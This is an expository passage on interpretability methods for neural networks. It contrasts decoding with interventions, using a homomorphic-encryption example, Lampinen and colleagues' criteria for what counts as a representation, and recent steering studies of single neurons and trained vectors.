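Adding two encrypted numbers gives a number that decrypts to the exclusive or of their bits. Multiplying them gives a number that decrypts to 1 only if both bits are 1, and these two operations are enough to build any calculation on bits. Yet we learn nothing useful from how similar the encrypted numbers are. B is closer to C, which stands for a different bit, than to A, which stands for the same bit. Real schemes use much larger numbers and extra steps that stop the small even numbers added during encryption from building up.

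No one has found a trained network whose features are as thoroughly hidden as they are under homomorphic encryption. Lampinen and colleagues note that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that the need for efficiency may be one reason brains and networks tend towards simpler formats. The example shows that a system need not represent the features it uses in an easily decodable way, but it is little guide to how often learned representations are hard to decode.

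### What interventions add

Similarity tables and decoders use only the hidden activity, but a network's function also depends on the later weights. An intervention tests their effect by changing the hidden activity and measuring how the output changes. In the movement example, adding 1 to the fly–swim unit raises the corresponding output by 1 in the original network and by 0.5 in the rescaled one. Together with the hidden patterns, these effects explain why the two networks give the same answers even though the distances between their hidden patterns differ.

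Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation to the extent that researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and that altering it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Either condition can hold without the other. A decoder might read a digit's class from units with zero outgoing weights, but switching those units off would not change the network's output. In the encryption example, adding 1 to A, B or C flips the bit that number stands for, so an experimenter without the key could discover that these numbers control the answer but still be unable to decode them.

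Interventions provide some of the best evidence about single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open models with the vectors that individual neurons add to the residual stream. This worked about as well as steering methods that need training. Such a result links a neuron to the model's behaviour, which a list of the texts that activate it cannot do.

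Steering a network along a direction may have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but steered the model towards an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show how often ordinary directions do. But one successful intervention isn't enough to establish that a direction has a fixed meaning.

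Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, across varied conditions, and then checking which representations account for each part of it. In their small networks that learned an easy and a hard feature, this would quickly show that the strongest hidden signal has no effect on one of the two outputs, so something else must produce that output. For a language model, however, nobody can yet list all the behaviours that need explaining.
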